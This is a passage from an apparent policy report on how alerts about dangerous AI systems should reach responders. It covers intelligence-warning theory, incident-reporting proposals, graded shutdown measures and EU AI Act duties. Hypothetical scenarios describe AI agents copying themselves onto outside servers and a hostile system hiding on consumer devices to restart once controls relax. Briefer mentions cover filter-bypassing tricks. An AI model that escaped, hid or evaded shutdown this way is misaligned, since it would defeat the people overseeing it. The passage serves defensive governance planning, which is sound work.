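With the costs from the previous example, checking alerts before acting costs less than ignoring them or acting on all of them. Across the 109 alerts, doing nothing would cost 9,000 units and shutting down every flagged system would cost 10,890. If each check costs 1 unit and causes no delay, checking first would cost about 2,320, including the losses from real cases that the check rejects. If half the loss occurs during the check, the total rises to about 6,370.

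These figures hold only if the second team checks the alerts independently. If it works from the same logs with the same assumptions, it will repeat many of the first team's mistakes. If it wrongly confirms half of the false alarms instead of 5%, about 50 get through, and only 14% of the confirmed alerts are real. Two departments that share a data feed may therefore be a weaker check than two people in one office who use different evidence.

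Whether reorganisation helps also depends on why a service gets things wrong. In a National Academies volume on intelligence analysis, McClelland uses signal detection theory to distinguish how well analysts understand an uncertain situation from the rule they use to decide when to raise an alarm. He applies the distinction to the attacks of 11 September 2001 and to the mistaken belief that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Reorganisation may correct a rule that produces too few or too many alarms, but it does little for analysts who can't tell a rogue AI agent from an ordinary one given a strange task.

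### Independence of judgement

Leaders committed to a policy tend to interpret evidence in its favour, which suggests that someone else should assess the danger. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* cites work by Douglas Borer, Stephen Twining and Randy Burkett, who argue that American intelligence produced unambiguous warnings about the Korean War, the Tet Offensive in Vietnam and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, but that presidents and defence officials pursuing other policies did not widely recognise them. Before the attacks of September 2001, Ikani notes, the American leadership had made missile defence the centrepiece of its security policy and was unreceptive to warnings about al-Qaida.

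These cases support the argument for independent analysis, but they also show its limits. The analysts already worked in separate agencies, and their independence helped them reach the right answer but did not help anyone act on it.

Betts argues in *Surprise Attack* that surprise attacks succeed mainly because political leaders disbelieve warnings, rather than because intelligence services fail to provide them.

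*Analysis, War, and Decision* goes further and claims that no reorganisation can prevent such failures. After the 1973 war, Israelis proposed a special intelligence adviser to the prime minister, more autonomy for civilian intelligence and a central evaluation unit. Betts points out that the United States already had close counterparts to all of these, and its intelligence services had still failed to foresee the war.

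Betts's deeper objection is that analysis and decision interact. What analysts look for depends on what leaders may do, and leaders' questions change what analysts notice. In an incident involving an AI system, responders might ask whether an agent's access to one server could be cut without disturbing the rest, and analysts would have to examine the traffic again to answer. An organisation that stopped work once it had delivered its assessment would be of little use to the responders.

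It is also unclear how much of the underlying evidence decision-makers should see. According to Betts's notes, American policymakers contributed to the intelligence failure in the Cyprus crisis of 1974 by paying attention to the latest raw data instead of refined analysis. In October 1973, officials made the opposite error and disregarded fresh warning signs that contradicted a finished assessment. A separate monitoring body would probably have to send both its conclusion and the main evidence, and stay available for questions.

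A second opinion can also leave decision-makers worse off. Betts notes that non-expert leaders struggle to judge between experts who disagree. If a monitoring body thinks an agent is escaping control and the responders' engineers think its behaviour is a software fault, a minister with an hour to decide may have no good way to choose. The two organisations should agree beforehand what to do while they disagree, such as suspending the agent's network access.

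Independence matters more when a warning crosses borders. In early 2022, the French and German governments remained unconvinced by American warnings that Russia would invade Ukraine. Ikani attributes this partly to the memory of Iraq, and quotes a French insider who said others considered American intelligence "prone to political manipulation". Governments might be just as suspicious if one country's security services warned them about a rival's AI model. An international monitor could be more credible, provided it had its own evidence. Getting that evidence can be difficult. The European Union's intelligence centre, for example, can't collect intelligence and relies on what member states provide.

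An AI monitor would also need to be independent of AI companies. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) considered a body that would combine many risk assessments into a single view, as the UN's climate panel does. Developers have commercial and geopolitical reasons to understate their systems' risks, but excluding them would reduce the legitimacy the body gets from broad participation. The paper treats this as a problem of political design at least as much as a technical one, and separating the monitor from the emergency responders would not solve it.

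### Sharing data with a body that cannot punish

Companies may tell a neutral body things they would hide from a regulator. The standard example is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* presents it as a response to companies' reluctance to share data directly with regulators, and recommends an AI centre that would serve as a neutral repository and help companies exchange information quickly.

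The best argument for having two organisations, rather than two teams in one, is that companies have to take it on trust when a regulator promises that its reporting team will not talk to its enforcement team. The promise is easier to believe if a different organisation holds the reports and has no power to fine anyone.

A cheaper alternative to a separate reporting body is to establish that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. The European code of practice for general-purpose AI includes this principle, and *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) argues that it encourages rapid sharing. The principle would let one authority both receive reports and respond to them. But companies may still fear what that authority will find when it investigates, so the principle is likely to reassure them less than a reporting body without enforcement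 powers would.

In an emergency, the neutral body cannot both keep a report confidential and let the authorities act on it. If a developer confides that a model has copied itself to an outside server, keeping the secret prevents anyone with authority from acting, while passing the report on may expose the developer to the regulator it had hoped to avoid. If the body made an exception to confidentiality for imminent serious harm, companies would be most tempted to withhold the reports that matter most, so the law would have to require those reports. Confidential sharing is better suited to near misses, where nobody has to act within hours.

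### Different skills

Warning does not necessarily require its own institution, even though judging incomplete evidence and carrying out a shutdown are different jobs. CIA guidance told analysts that "every analyst is a warning analyst" and that sound general methods were the best assurance of good warning, as quoted in the preface to an essay by Jack Davis, a longtime specialist in the agency's analytical methods. The American government nevertheless kept a National Intelligence Officer for Warning from 1978 to 2011, as Ikani notes, so it evidently saw some use in giving one person that job.

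Career incentives may matter more than skills. *Analysis, War, and Decision* mentions that American military promotion standards once penalised intelligence officers, which discouraged competent people from intelligence work. The individual services had corrected this by the early 1970s, but the separate Defense Intelligence Agency had not. An AI monitoring body that borrowed staff from safety institutes or ministries could have the same problem if those employers promoted people mainly for in-house work.

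Specialists in advanced AI are scarce, and much of their knowledge is useful for both early warning and emergency response. An engineer who can tell why an agent is opening unexpected connections may also know best how to stop it. If two organisations competed for these specialists, each could end up with too little expertise. They could share a technical team, but their checks on each other's work would then be less independent.

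### Lost context and delay

Passing information between organisations takes time, and some of it may be lost. The Hoover Institution's *Strategic Surprise* (2026) describes how, before September 2001, legal and cultural barriers kept foreign intelligence agencies and domestic law enforcement from sharing information in time, both internally and with each other. Pieces of information that might have been alarming together seemed less so separately. Similarly, an AI monitor might know that an agent had contacted a strange server while a regulator knew that the agent's developer had just disabled a safeguard, and neither fact alone would justify much of a response.

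The delay also has to fit inside the intervention window, W, so the time available for verification is whatever the other steps leave:

t(verify) < W − t(detect) − t(notify) − t(decide) − t(act)

Suppose the window is 24 hours, detection takes 5, notification 1, the decision 4 and the action 2. Analysts then have less than 12 hours to verify the danger. If a second organisation needs 6 hours to repeat the analysis before it will act, the analysts have less than 6. Faster detectors can make up for some of the lost time, but it may be easier to let the second organisation's engineers join the analysis from the start.

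This condition is a minimum, because damage may be accumulating throughout the window. If harm grows steadily over those 24 hours, a quarter of the loss occurs during a 6-hour check and half during a 12-hour check. In the cost-loss example, the probability that justifies an immediate shutdown is 28.3% for the shorter check and 16.5% for the longer one. Harm from an AI agent that copies itself might grow much more suddenly, in which case an hour's delay near the end would allow far more damage than an hour's delay at the beginning.

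Ikani reports a similar idea from the political scientist James Wirtz, who wrote that warnings become less useful after a critical point because defenders need time to mobilise. By the time the last messages about a Japanese attack reached Pearl Harbor on the morning of 7 December 1941, it may have been too late for effective military action. But Ikani also points out that analysts who shorten their assessment to get a warning out quickly may make it less accurate.

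### Warnings that nobody has to heed

A separate monitor can give accurate, timely warnings and still be ignored. Political scientists call this the warning-response problem, and George and Holl (1997), in *The Warning-Response Problem and Missed Opportunities in Preventive Diplomacy*, examined it in wars and humanitarian crises. They wrote that specialists disagree about the scope of preventive diplomacy but all accept that it needs early warning. Almost three decades of experience suggest that warning is far from enough. *Warning Without Response*, from the NYU Center on International Cooperation, reports that even robust early warning systems for conflict rarely prompt timely political action, and that designers seldom connect them to specific preventive measures.

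Meyer, Otto and colleagues (2010) argue in *Recasting the Warning-Response Problem* that researchers have concentrated on better prediction and neglected the conditions under which policymakers notice, accept and prioritise warnings. They treat a warning as an attempt at persuasion. They also accuse many critics of hindsight bias, because leaders who decline to act may have other dangers to attend to, and prevention in one place can use up resources or create new risks elsewhere.

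Warners are also partly at fault when their warnings go unheeded. Meyer, De Franco and Otto (2019), in *When Are Warnings Heeded and What Can Warners Do?*, found that earlier research had counted too many documents as warnings and exaggerated how persuasive they were. Most of these documents were not clearly presented as warnings, or they hedged or buried the relevant passage. According to King's College London's account of the research, whether a warning persuades depends partly on the relationship between its source and its recipient. This favours close contact between monitors and responders, and it puts an international body at a disadvantage if its analysts have never met the officials they need to convince.

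Joining the functions can reduce the need for persuasion. Meyer, Otto and colleagues discuss regional and local systems, such as the Conflict Early Warning and Response Mechanism, that include their own means of response. The people who receive the warning have a stake in preventing the conflict, so the designers expect them to act on it more readily than a distant government would. But local responders may be overwhelmed, or opponents may block them for political reasons, and then the warning has to go to outsiders. A national AI regulator could face the same difficulty if a dangerous system moved to servers abroad.

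Even recipients who are receptive to a warning may assume that someone else will act. One of Ikani's conditions for a fully successful warning is that decision-makers understand that they are responsible for considering a response. That responsibility can easily become diffuse when several ministries, companies and safety institutes receive the same alert. For AI systems that developers use internally, *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) proposes keeping the functions separate by dividing the work among finders, coordinators and defenders, with bodies such as the EU AI Office and the UK AI Security Institute as coordinators. It also assigns responsibility for the response before any incident occurs, so that nobody has to settle this when time is short.

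### Two decisions, in one organisation or two

The arguments about the harm caused by errors justify separating the decision to open an inquiry from the decision to order a shutdown. Weak evidence should be enough to open an inquiry, but a shutdown should require more unless delay would do too much harm. One organisation can make both decisions if its monitoring team may open an inquiry and issue an alert without the head of response's permission.

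Whether a second organisation is worth having depends largely on how much independence it adds and how much time it takes. For a rough comparison using the earlier figures, suppose that a single organisation checks its alerts instantly, but its reviewers wrongly confirm half of the false alarms. Handling the 109 alerts then costs about 6,810 units. A separate organisation that wrongly confirms only 5% of the false alarms costs 2,320 units plus any loss that occurs during the handoff. Its total cost is lower as long as less than about 55% of the loss occurs in that time.

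An internal team with its own evidence and direct access to the organisation's leaders might do as well as a separate monitor without the delay, which is a reason to try one first. The case for an internal team would be weakest where the organisation also develops the dangerous system, as Miotti's consortium would, or where companies refuse to share data with anyone who can punish them. In those cases, a separate monitor is probably worth some delay, but its warnings should go to a named recipient who must reply by a deadline that leaves time for the emergency response.

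## Proposed procedures for moving from an alert to intervention

Researchers' proposed procedures for AI emergencies place more requirements on the sender of a warning than on its recipient. A developer may have 24 hours to report an incident, for example, while the official who receives the report has no deadline. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study from the research organisation RAND, found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response, and no consistent approach to escalation in developers' own safety frameworks. It recommended that developers write and rehearse escalation protocols, and that governments consider mandatory reporting and protect employees who raise the alarm. Other researchers have proposed more detailed procedures for parts of this process.

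### Reporting an incident within 24 hours

*AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes a three-phase route from developers to a government agency, modelled on American rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research.

The first takes place before a model's public release. The developer writes a "national security case", a structured argument, backed by test results, that the model poses no unacceptable risk of, for example, a large cyberattack. An incident is then any event that weakens a claim in the case. If the developer claimed that its model could not help an amateur attack a power grid, and then finds someone using it for that, it must report an incident. This makes incidents faster to identify. Under the OECD's definition of a serious hazard, the staff on duty would have to judge whether an event "could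 plausibly" lead to serious harm, perhaps without a power grid expert available. Ortega moves much of that judgement to before the release, when there is more time to make it.

The second phase begins when the developer discovers an incident. The developer must notify the agency immediately, and within 24 hours at the latest. Both sides have designated contacts, and the agency monitors a telephone line or email address around the clock. The first message briefly describes the events leading up to the incident, its effects and the developer's response. If the incident is urgent, the agency contains it directly or coordinates others who can.

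In the third phase, once the danger has passed, the agency can demand documents, logs and access to the model to find the root cause. It can then require all relevant developers to improve their safeguards.

Ortega illustrates the regime with an invented attack on an electricity grid. A developer discovers that someone has used its model for spear-phishing, writing deceptive messages tailored to the grid's employees. The developer had claimed in its case that its safeguards could withstand attempts to get around them, so this is an incident. Six hours later, its staff ring the agency and pass on what they know about the attacker's identity and plans. They have already blocked the attacker's known internet addresses. The agency warns the grid operator, checks that the attack has not yet happened and gives the addresses to the police. Twenty days after the report, it opens an investigation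 and finds a new trick that got past the model's filter. It then orders developers to test their models against similar tricks before release.

This case is favourable for the regime because the developer understands what happened and wants to help, and the agency mainly has to warn a potential victim. A developer that refused to suspend a profitable model would be a harder test. Ortega specifies two legal powers, to gather information and to impose better safeguards, both in the third phase. He wants the agency to contain incidents, but he does not say whether it could order a developer to withdraw a model while the danger lasts, or how quickly it would have to decide.

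The 24-hour reporting deadline also has a loophole. It runs from the discovery of an incident, so a developer that spends three days debating whether an event weakens a claim could still report on time. The regime covers only models that the public can use, although Ortega notes that developers could write similar cases for internal ones.

### Reporting a capability before anyone misuses it

An alert can go out earlier, when tests show that a model could do something dangerous. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, proposed a process for reporting such findings in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), after interviews with 66 experts. The process borrows from cybersecurity, where researchers often report a software flaw privately so that the maker can fix it before criminals learn of it.

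A finder, such as a developer or an outside tester, sends evidence of a dangerous capability to a coordinator, preferably a US government office. The coordinator sorts the reports and forwards the important ones to defenders, who can respond to the danger. For a cyber capability, the defenders might be a government agency and the companies that run critical infrastructure. For a biological one, they might include firms that make synthetic DNA.

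In the think tank's example, a developer finds partway through training that its model can break into critical infrastructure. The developer tells the coordinator, who informs CISA, the American cybersecurity agency. CISA verifies the result and takes it to the National Security Council while the developer tightens its security. Government agencies and the developer then use the model to find and repair weaknesses in infrastructure. A year later, an adversary builds a similar model and attacks, but the attack has little effect.

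This procedure allows time for repairs, which is useful when other developers will probably reach the same capability soon. It works much less well when an agent is already escaping, because each additional office involved adds delay.

Companies and testers also have reasons not to report what they find. Companies fear that the government will leak their secrets. Testers may fear prosecution, since getting a model to work out classified nuclear information could carry criminal penalties, and checking whether a model has an illegal capability may itself be a crime. The think tank therefore wants legal protection for reports to the coordinator.

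*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examines how the US federal government could respond to a warning of an AI emergency. In one scenario, a company uses AI to speed up its own AI research until nobody can control the result. Some employees see the danger coming but do not know whom to contact or whether anyone would take them seriously. The paper proposes at least one hotline with staff trained to recognise an AI emergency. It also proposes an emergency unit, plans for specific scenarios and a clearer division of responsibility between agencies.

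Wasil and colleagues propose that within the first 48 hours the government halt development of the dangerous system, secure its weights (the learned numbers that make up a model, which a thief could copy and run) and convene AI and national security experts. If it is unclear who must sign the order to halt, settling that could take up much of the 48 hours.

In 2024, an executive order required developers to share certain test results with the federal government, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California and New York have since passed their own reporting laws, with California's taking effect on 1 January 2026 and New York's a year later. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, called the federal AI Action Plan an ambitious foundation but a high-level blueprint that left open questions about implementation and legal authority. The state laws give large developers clearer duties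 to report, but in late 2025 it was still uncertain what the federal government could do with an urgent report.

### Thresholds fixed in advance

Researchers in China have started from the country's existing emergency law. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, the 2026 conference version of *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, works through the law's four phases. A national standards committee had already applied the same phases to generative AI in its September 2025 guidelines, which sort incidents into ten categories and four severity levels.

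For the prevention phase, the paper recommends that each developer adopt a frontier safety policy that sets danger thresholds and safeguards in advance. Companies and authorities would also set up channels for reporting incidents. In the warning phase, developers would test their models regularly and watch for suspicious requests, while computing providers would look for systems copying themselves. In the response phase, a developer would report to the authorities and suspend or restrict a dangerous model, for its own staff as well as the public. Computing providers could withhold the hardware that a self-copying system needs, and outside experts vetted beforehand could help with repairs. Recovery would include an inquiry into what failed, without blaming individuals.

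A framework published in July 2025 by the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, shows how such thresholds might work. A model that approaches a "yellow line" needs stronger protection and more oversight. If the model crosses a "red line", this can lead to restrictions on its further development or release. Setting these thresholds in advance allows people to intervene before an incident and to debate the response before a particular product is at stake.

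The paper describes its approach as closer to fire-resistant building codes than to fire escapes, so it discusses thresholds more than who would order a shutdown. Its thresholds depend on the developer testing honestly and keeping its commitments. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate. The paper treats this as a reason to put such commitments into law, and recommends that Chinese regulators do so.

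### Restricting, withdrawing and shutting down

A recipient of an alert who can choose only between doing nothing and shutting a model down completely will probably hesitate. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), an earlier design from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, sets out intermediate measures for developers. They can block particular users, limit how many requests a model answers, remove features such as access to outside tools, or forbid high-stakes uses. If these measures are not enough, developers can take the model off the market, cut its power or destroy it.

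Two invented cases show how a developer might choose a response. In the first, a company raises the hourly limit on requests, and journalists then discover that political forces are using its model to destabilise a small country's government. The company restores the earlier limit for everyone except approved safety-critical customers, such as emergency services. It lifts this restriction months later, after identifying the culprits and adding safeguards.

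In the second case, attackers use another company's leaked model to defeat the filters on a more capable one, which starts giving out dangerous biological information. The developer considers keeping the service open to trusted customers but realises the attackers could break into those customers' accounts, so it withdraws the model completely and helps safety-critical customers switch to weaker systems or human operators.

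O'Brien and colleagues allow for both automatic and manual triggers for intervention. Automatic triggers suit failures that spread quickly, while manual ones let people respond to problems that the preset rules don't cover. They also want developers to arrange fallback systems before an emergency, because withdrawing a model becomes harder as more customers depend on it. Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew its scientific model Galactica after three days, before many users depended on either.

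These measures work only if the developer controls access to the model. Once people can download a system and run it themselves, the authorities have to act on its users instead. In early 2026, for example, Chinese regulators restricted the use of OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, in government agencies and state-owned companies because of concerns about data security.

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, extends the range of measures to incidents that a developer cannot stop alone. He distinguishes accidents, such as many AI systems interacting too fast for anyone to intervene, from cases in which a system works against the people trying to control it. For accidents, he recommends circuit breakers that act automatically and reset quickly; for adversarial systems, deliberate escalation, with each measure kept in place until someone verifies that the threat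 is gone.

Gruetzemacher sorts incidents into three classes by the measures they justify. Class 0 needs only local measures, up to disrupting a single data centre. Class 1 justifies cutting off groups of data centres or parts of a network, or disabling robots. Class 2 justifies shutting down critical infrastructure, including electricity, which could disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people. He reserves Class 2 for the imminent loss of humanity's control over its own future.

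Distinguishing accidents from adversaries is sensible, but responders may not know which they are facing, so the first measure should suit both. It could take effect as quickly as a circuit breaker but stay in place until someone has established the cause, because an automatic restart, though convenient after an accident, would be dangerous if the system were hiding.

The table combines these proposals into five grades. The actions in the first three come mainly from O'Brien and colleagues, and the last two correspond to Gruetzemacher's Classes 1 and 2. The right-hand column is inferred from how much damage a mistaken order could do.

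| Grade | Action | Who could order it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Monitor the system more closely and preserve its logs | The developer or the agency's duty officer |
| 2 | Limit requests, block users or remove access to outside tools | The developer or the agency's duty officer |
| 3 | Suspend the model or disconnect the data centre that runs it | The developer's security chief or the head of the agency |
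| 4 | Cut off several data centres or part of a network | A minister with legal authority |
| 5 | Shut down power or other critical infrastructure | The head of government |

The step from grade 3 to grade 4 is much larger than the others. Gruetzemacher thinks an incident is unlikely to require closing just two or three data centres, because a system that has spread beyond one has probably spread widely. There may be no moderate measure left at that point, which is a good reason to authorise the first three grades in advance.

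### A specification for the handoff

None of these procedures covers the whole process of moving from an alert to intervention, but together they supply many of its parts. One is the severity scale in the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk*, which grades warning signs by how widespread and harmful they are. Level 2 includes isolated incidents in systems already in use, level 3 consistent patterns across different uses, and level 4 widespread incidents, deliberate concealment or measurable harm. At level 5, the means of control have failed and corrective measures no longer work.

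An alert should state the event's severity level separately from the sender's confidence. A 5% chance of a level 5 event and a 90% chance of a level 2 event need different responses, and a single label such as "high risk" would hide the difference.

| Element | Requirement | Source or inference |
|---|---|---|
| Content of the alert | Events, effects and measures taken; also where the system is running, what is unknown and how long responders have | First three items from Ortega; the rest inferred |
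| Stated confidence | Severity level, with a separate probability range | Levels from the Institute for Security and Technology; probability range inferred |
| Recipient and deputy | A named duty officer and deputy, reachable at all hours | Contact points and 24-hour line from Ortega; deputy inferred |
| Duty to acknowledge | A personal reply within minutes | Inferred |
| Deadline for a decision | A decision with reasons, by a time that depends on the intervention window | Inferred |
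| Graded actions | Grades 1 to 3 authorised in advance; higher grades need a political decision | Actions from O'Brien and colleagues and Gruetzemacher; division of authority inferred |
| Appeal | A named superior who takes over if the recipient misses the deadline | Inferred |
| Return of information | The sender learns the decision and the outcome; developers get new tests | New tests from Ortega; reply to the sender inferred |
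| Standing down | Verified neutralisation, a tested repair and independent approval | First two from Gruetzemacher and O'Brien and colleagues; compulsory approval inferred |

Most of the inferred requirements apply to the recipient. An example with invented times shows why they matter. Suppose a cloud provider notices at midnight that an AI agent is copying itself onto rented servers. Its engineers estimate that by noon there will be too many copies to remove. They confirm the behaviour and send an alert at 2 a.m. If the duty officer has not replied by 2:15, the alert goes to the deputy. Either can have the agent's network access cut immediately, as a grade 2 measure.

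Suppose also that a wider disconnection would take two hours and an appeal one hour. The recipient must then decide by 9 a.m. to leave time for an appeal. An earlier deadline, perhaps 5 a.m., would be safer, since the engineers' estimate could be wrong. With only a 24-hour reporting rule, the provider could legally wait until the following midnight, 12 hours after the window had closed.

The appeal should go to someone who can make the decision, such as the minister responsible for the agency. A complaint to an ombudsman would be too slow. The sender should also be able to appeal against a refusal, but only if they have new evidence or can point to a specific error. Otherwise, every disagreement would reach the minister.

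The procedure also needs a default for when nobody replies. Gruetzemacher wants circuit breakers to fail safe, so that a system is disconnected if its breaker stops working. He also suggests that the people running infrastructure may need instructions to shut it down if they cannot reach anyone in charge. Disconnection by default is reasonable for a single agent or model, but it seems much too dangerous for a power grid, because anyone who could cut the telephone lines, including a hostile AI system, might cause a national blackout. A failure to reply should therefore trigger only the first three grades.

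### A developer that is both witness and suspect

The developer usually knows most about a dangerous model and can often stop it fastest. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* notes that the developer may be the most important party in the initial response to a loss of control. But the developer may also have caused the emergency, and admitting this could lead it to lose customers, face lawsuits or fall behind a competitor. O'Brien and colleagues recognise these disincentives, although their procedure relies on developers to restrict their own models.

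Excluding the developer would be a mistake because outside engineers would need time to understand a system that the developer could suspend in minutes. The developer should be free to apply restrictions immediately but should not have sole authority to declare the incident over.

The agency needs sources besides the company's official contact. Wasil and colleagues recommend regular interviews with employees of leading AI companies, a hotline, and government auditors stationed inside companies whose systems affect national security, modelled on the resident inspectors at nuclear plants. In their scenario, the company's safety team asks for a pause and its leaders refuse. If the agency accepted alerts only from the official contact, it would never hear from the safety team. The duty officer should therefore also accept alerts from employees, auditors and cloud providers, and should check serious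 ones with someone outside the developer's chain of command.

An emergency measure taken in good faith can still destroy evidence. O'Brien and colleagues list deleting the model and its data as a possible correction. But in Ortega's example, the investigators need the attacker's full exchanges with the model, and they run new requests through it to work out how the attack succeeded. A developer should therefore have to preserve the logs and a secure, disconnected copy of the model before deleting anything, unless keeping the copy would be too dangerous. Someone other than the developer should decide whether that exception applies.

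The no-blame inquiry that the Chinese proposal recommends may encourage employees to speak openly, but it cannot be the only inquiry if managers are suspected of hiding an incident. The authorities could protect employees' statements to safety investigators and have a separate regulator examine whether the company broke the law.

### False alarms and secrecy

Companies may report too much as well as too little. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* warns that vague definitions encourage over-reporting, because companies want to avoid liability for omissions. The coordinator and the defenders could then receive more reports than they can handle.

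Ortega expects national security cases to reduce false alarms, but a poorly written case could cause more of them. If a developer claims that its safeguards are robust, any trick that gets past them arguably weakens the claim, and users of popular models keep finding such tricks. If the developer makes few claims, it has little to report. Ortega suggests that the agency review each case before release and insist on broad claims, such as that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Broad claims make omissions harder but leave more room for argument about what weakens a claim, and Ortega does not settle the standard of evidence.

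The agency can act on weak alerts if its first measures cause little disruption. A duty officer who receives a low-confidence alert can have the developer preserve logs and restrict one agent while analysts check the alert. The agency should not punish senders for honest mistakes, but it should tell them when they were wrong and why. O'Brien and colleagues similarly want security analysts to work with a system's developers and users to adjust its alarms, so that the alarms catch real problems without too many false positives.

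Publishing a dangerous capability too early helps attackers, while keeping it secret leaves potential victims unprotected. The think tank proposes giving defenders private access to the findings first. Different recipients need different details. The grid operator in Ortega's example needs to know what the deceptive messages look like and which internet addresses the attacker uses, but not the method used to bypass the model's filter, which could help someone repeat the attack.

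An alert could have two parts: a short warning that the duty officer can forward immediately and a restricted annex for investigators. The duty officer should have advance permission to send the warning, because legal review could delay it until the emergency is over. Setting a date to review the annex's restrictions would also help, since companies and governments both have reasons to keep embarrassing incidents quiet after the danger has passed.

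### Alerts between rival states

Sending an alert to another country may reveal how a government monitors foreign networks or what its companies' models can do. Participants in exercises described in RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* considered whether to share threat intelligence only with trusted partners or more widely, including with potential adversaries. Sharing only with trusted partners better protects the sender's secrets, but it does little good if the dangerous system is running on an adversary's servers.

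The two-part alert could help here too. The sender could give the other government the addresses of the affected servers and ask it to disconnect them, without explaining which model was involved or how it had learned of the problem. The receiving government could check the servers itself, so it would not have to trust the sender's analysis. It might still suspect a trick to disable something valuable, so a request to isolate a few servers for an hour is more likely to succeed than a demand to close a data centre.

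If the other government refuses or does not reply, the sender cannot appeal further, because no superior has authority over both countries. The sender can block traffic from the affected servers at its own networks, and it could also attack the servers. Gruetzemacher observes that containing a system that has spread worldwide will require either coordination or violations of other countries' sovereignty, but his framework does not cover the geopolitics. Wasil and colleagues mention preemptively disrupting a suspected attacker's cyber operations to prevent the theft of a model. The other side might reasonably see that as an attack, which could turn a technical emergency into a military one. Duty officers should therefore not have advance permission for such operations.

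One government may also want to stop a system that its rivals have an interest in developing further. In the scenario of runaway AI research, Wasil and colleagues think the United States would have to seek a verifiable agreement with China or risk racing it towards systems that neither could control. Negotiators could not finish such an agreement during an emergency. Chatham House makes the more modest suggestion that international institutions keep ready-made tools for specific kinds of crisis, so that governments can act without waiting for a comprehensive treaty. A standard alert form and a list of duty officers would be an easy place to start, though governments would still decide during the crisis whether to use them.

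### Standing down

Ending an emergency measure too early can undo its effect. Gruetzemacher distinguishes containment, which stops a system from operating freely, from neutralisation, which removes the threat. If responders reconnect the network before neutralising the system, they return to roughly the situation they started with.

After an accident, neutralisation may require only switching off the mechanism that linked several AI systems together. An adversarial system could be much harder to remove. Gruetzemacher imagines one that hides parts of itself on consumers' devices, along with a small program that monitors the news and restarts the system when the authorities begin to relax their controls. This is speculative, and he notes that it would take long-term planning and strong hacking or persuasion skills. Responders who took the possibility seriously would have to avoid publishing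 a detailed timetable for lifting the controls.

O'Brien and colleagues describe a more ordinary recovery in their second case. The developer trains its defences against the leaked model, tests whether the repair works and perhaps asks outsiders to certify the result before restoring the service. Gruetzemacher recommends first returning systems in a restricted "safe mode" for diagnosis. Together, these proposals suggest restoring service in stages, starting with a few low-risk users, then the general public, and restoring access to outside tools last.

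Restrictions also need a time limit, because officials may find it safer to leave a system switched off than to take responsibility for its return. Each order could expire after a fixed period unless the agency gives reasons for renewing it. If anyone suspects that the system is adversarial, expiry should trigger a review by a higher authority instead of an automatic restart. The developer would have to show that the repair works, and the agency would have to justify keeping uninvolved hospitals or businesses disconnected.

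The people who sent the original alert should help plan the restart. They know what the first failure looked like, and they will need to know which safeguards have changed in order to recognise a second one.

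## Who receives AI warnings and who can act under current rules

California and the European Union require developers to report AI incidents, and New York will do so from January 2027. The Future Society objects that "reporting is not response", because the United States has no federal plan for when a system crosses a dangerous capability threshold. The objection is right about California and New York, whose AI laws give the recipient of a report no power to stop anything. It applies less to the EU, where the European Commission can have a model taken off the market. Internationally, a UN scientific panel can assess risks but not act on them, and the United States and China have announced an incident channel but have published no rules for it.

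### Incident reports under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets one reporting duty for high-risk AI systems and another for the most capable general-purpose models.

High-risk systems include software that helps run an electricity grid or select job applicants. Under Article 73, a provider (the company that puts the system on the market) must report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority, a national regulator, in the country where it happened. A serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of the following:

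- death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The provider must report the incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it, or within 10 days if someone has died and 2 days if the incident has disrupted critical infrastructure. The provider can send an incomplete report first and add the rest later.

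Article 73 also requires the authority to take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the report. Under the EU's general rules on product safety, these can include a recall. Most of the procedures proposed by researchers set no deadline for the recipient. Before informing the authorities, the provider may not alter the system in any way that could hamper a later inquiry into the causes.

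Little of this is likely to matter before the end of 2027. Amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as lifts. Article 73 applies only to high-risk systems, so it presumably will have no practical effect until those dates.

The duty for general-purpose models is already in force. Article 55 covers models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to have. Their providers must report serious incidents, and possible ways of correcting them, to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The reports are due "without undue delay", but the Act doesn't specify a number of days.

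The Code of Practice for general-purpose models, a voluntary document from 2025 that developers can use to show that they comply with the Act, does set deadlines for the first report:

- 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's weights or a model copying itself out
- 10 days for a death
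- 15 days for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment

Developers then send updates at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code. Meta declined to sign when the Code was published, so it must comply with Article 55 but not with these fixed deadlines.

The deadlines start when the developer learns that its model was involved, which may be well after the damage begins. Even a developer that notices immediately has five days to report that its model has copied itself onto someone else's servers. That is enough time to write a useful first report, but far too long if the AI Office is supposed to help contain the model.

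### Qualified alerts from the scientific panel

The AI Act also lets independent experts raise an alarm before any harm occurs. Under Article 90, the scientific panel that advises the AI Office can send the office a "qualified alert" if the panel has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The alert must give reasons, describe the facts and include a contact at the provider.

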